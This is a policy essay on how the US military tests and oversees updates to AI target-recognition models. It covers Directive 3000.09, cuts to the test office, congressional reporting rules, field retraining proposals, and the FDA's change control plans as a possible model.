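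The military is meanwhile shrinking the office that would have to test the results. Directive 3000.09 gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the weapons programmes, a say in what testing follows a change. In May 2025, Hegseth cut that office to 46 people, about half its earlier size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that Government Accountability Office auditors found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. The account is second-hand and from a little-known outlet, but it is consistent with the cuts to the test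 office.

Congress has responded mainly by requiring reports. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 or any waiver within 30 days, and must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. None of these requirements applies to a model update that stays within an earlier approval.

A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. Basumallik and colleagues explain that this framework is due in June 2027 and that the first assessments of major systems must be complete by January 2028. At ten updates a year, a model in service today would go through about ten more versions by then. The law sets no minimum performance, and it counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, which might exclude a detector that a few specialists operate.

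The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the directive's review process into law with criteria for testing, require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository recorded which version of a model was running each time, it could be used to work out how often an update makes a weapon worse, a figure missing from the public debate. The draft would make the test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also includes an incident reporting programme and a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework".

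### Retraining between engagements

Some military writers want far more than ten updates a year. For example, the Australian Army Research Centre's proposal would let soldiers retrain their systems between engagements. This is appealing because the soldiers saw how the enemy hid its vehicles that morning, and a central office might take months to act on their report.

Fully testing every version is not feasible. A unit that retrained its model once a week would produce 52 versions a year and, at 3,000 trials per version, would need 156,000 trials. Ten units that retrained separately would need more than 1.5 million.

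Soldiers can compare the old and new versions on recorded data, even in the field. A computer that handles 100 pictures a second can run one version on 10,000 recorded pictures in under two minutes. If the two versions give different answers on 200 of them and a soldier spends half a minute on each, the review takes an hour and forty minutes. The soldiers could reject any version that makes a new mistake about an ambulance and go back to the old one.

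But the comparison cannot show whether the new version copes with the new camouflage that led the soldiers to retrain it. Their new pictures would also come from one battle, with the same ground, light and camera. If nearly all of them show enemy tanks, the model could learn to associate the ground with enemy tanks, as happened with the ally's camera. The people judging the new version would also be the ones who need it the next morning.

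It would be safer for a central team to train and test several versions in advance, perhaps for desert, town and snow, and let soldiers choose among them. Soldiers could no longer respond to something nobody had foreseen, but they could still send their pictures back for the next tested version. Australia has ratified Additional Protocol I, so its army would also face the question of when a retrained model becomes a new weapon. If every retrained model counted as one, soldiers could not lawfully retrain a weapon overnight without a lawyer's review.

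### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have partly solved a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software, such as programs that look for signs of disease in X-rays. Under the older rules, a maker that retrained its software to improve it often had to apply again for each significant change. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the product, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

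A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining on X-rays from additional types of scanner. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, keep the test data separate, retrain the model and deliver the update, and which scores the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The maker can release a retrained version without a new application only if it meets the plan's criteria. A significant change that the plan does not describe, such as detecting another disease, needs a new application.

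For a drone that looks for tanks, an army might write a plan that allows retraining on more pictures of vehicles already covered, taken with the same cameras in the same region. Each new version would have to make no new mistakes on 3,000 independent recordings of each kind of protected vehicle, and people would have to examine any other answers that changed. The plan wouldn't cover a new sensor, region or kind of target. Directive 3000.09 already allows such a plan because it lets senior officials decide the scope of what they approve, but it doesn't require them to describe future updates.

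Much of the value of such a plan is that the army would set the passing score before anyone had trained the new version, and so before anyone had a reason to lower it. The army could also adapt a rule from the FDA scheme. When a company compares a new product with a similar one already on the market, it has to use the version of the older product that the FDA authorised, not one changed under a plan. If the army similarly measured every update against its last fully tested version, it would stop small losses from building up unnoticed.

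Other parts of the scheme depend on conditions that armies lack. Last year's X-rays remain a fair test of next year's software because pneumonia does not change its appearance when a model learns to detect it. In war, the most urgent updates are made because the enemy has adapted, and a plan written in advance would usually not cover them.

Hospitals also usually find out later whether the software was right, from further tests or from the course of the illness, and can report its mistakes. After an air strike, nobody may be able to reach the site to check whether the burnt-out vehicle was a tank or a tractor. Without that information, an army can't easily tell whether a version that passed its tests is doing well in use. A plan would still let it reject versions that fail on known cases.

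The FDA doesn't sell the products it authorises, and it can act against a company that departs from its plan. A defence ministry would approve plans for its own weapons, under pressure from its own commanders. An independent test office could do part of the regulator's job if it had enough staff to check the results and the authority to block a release.
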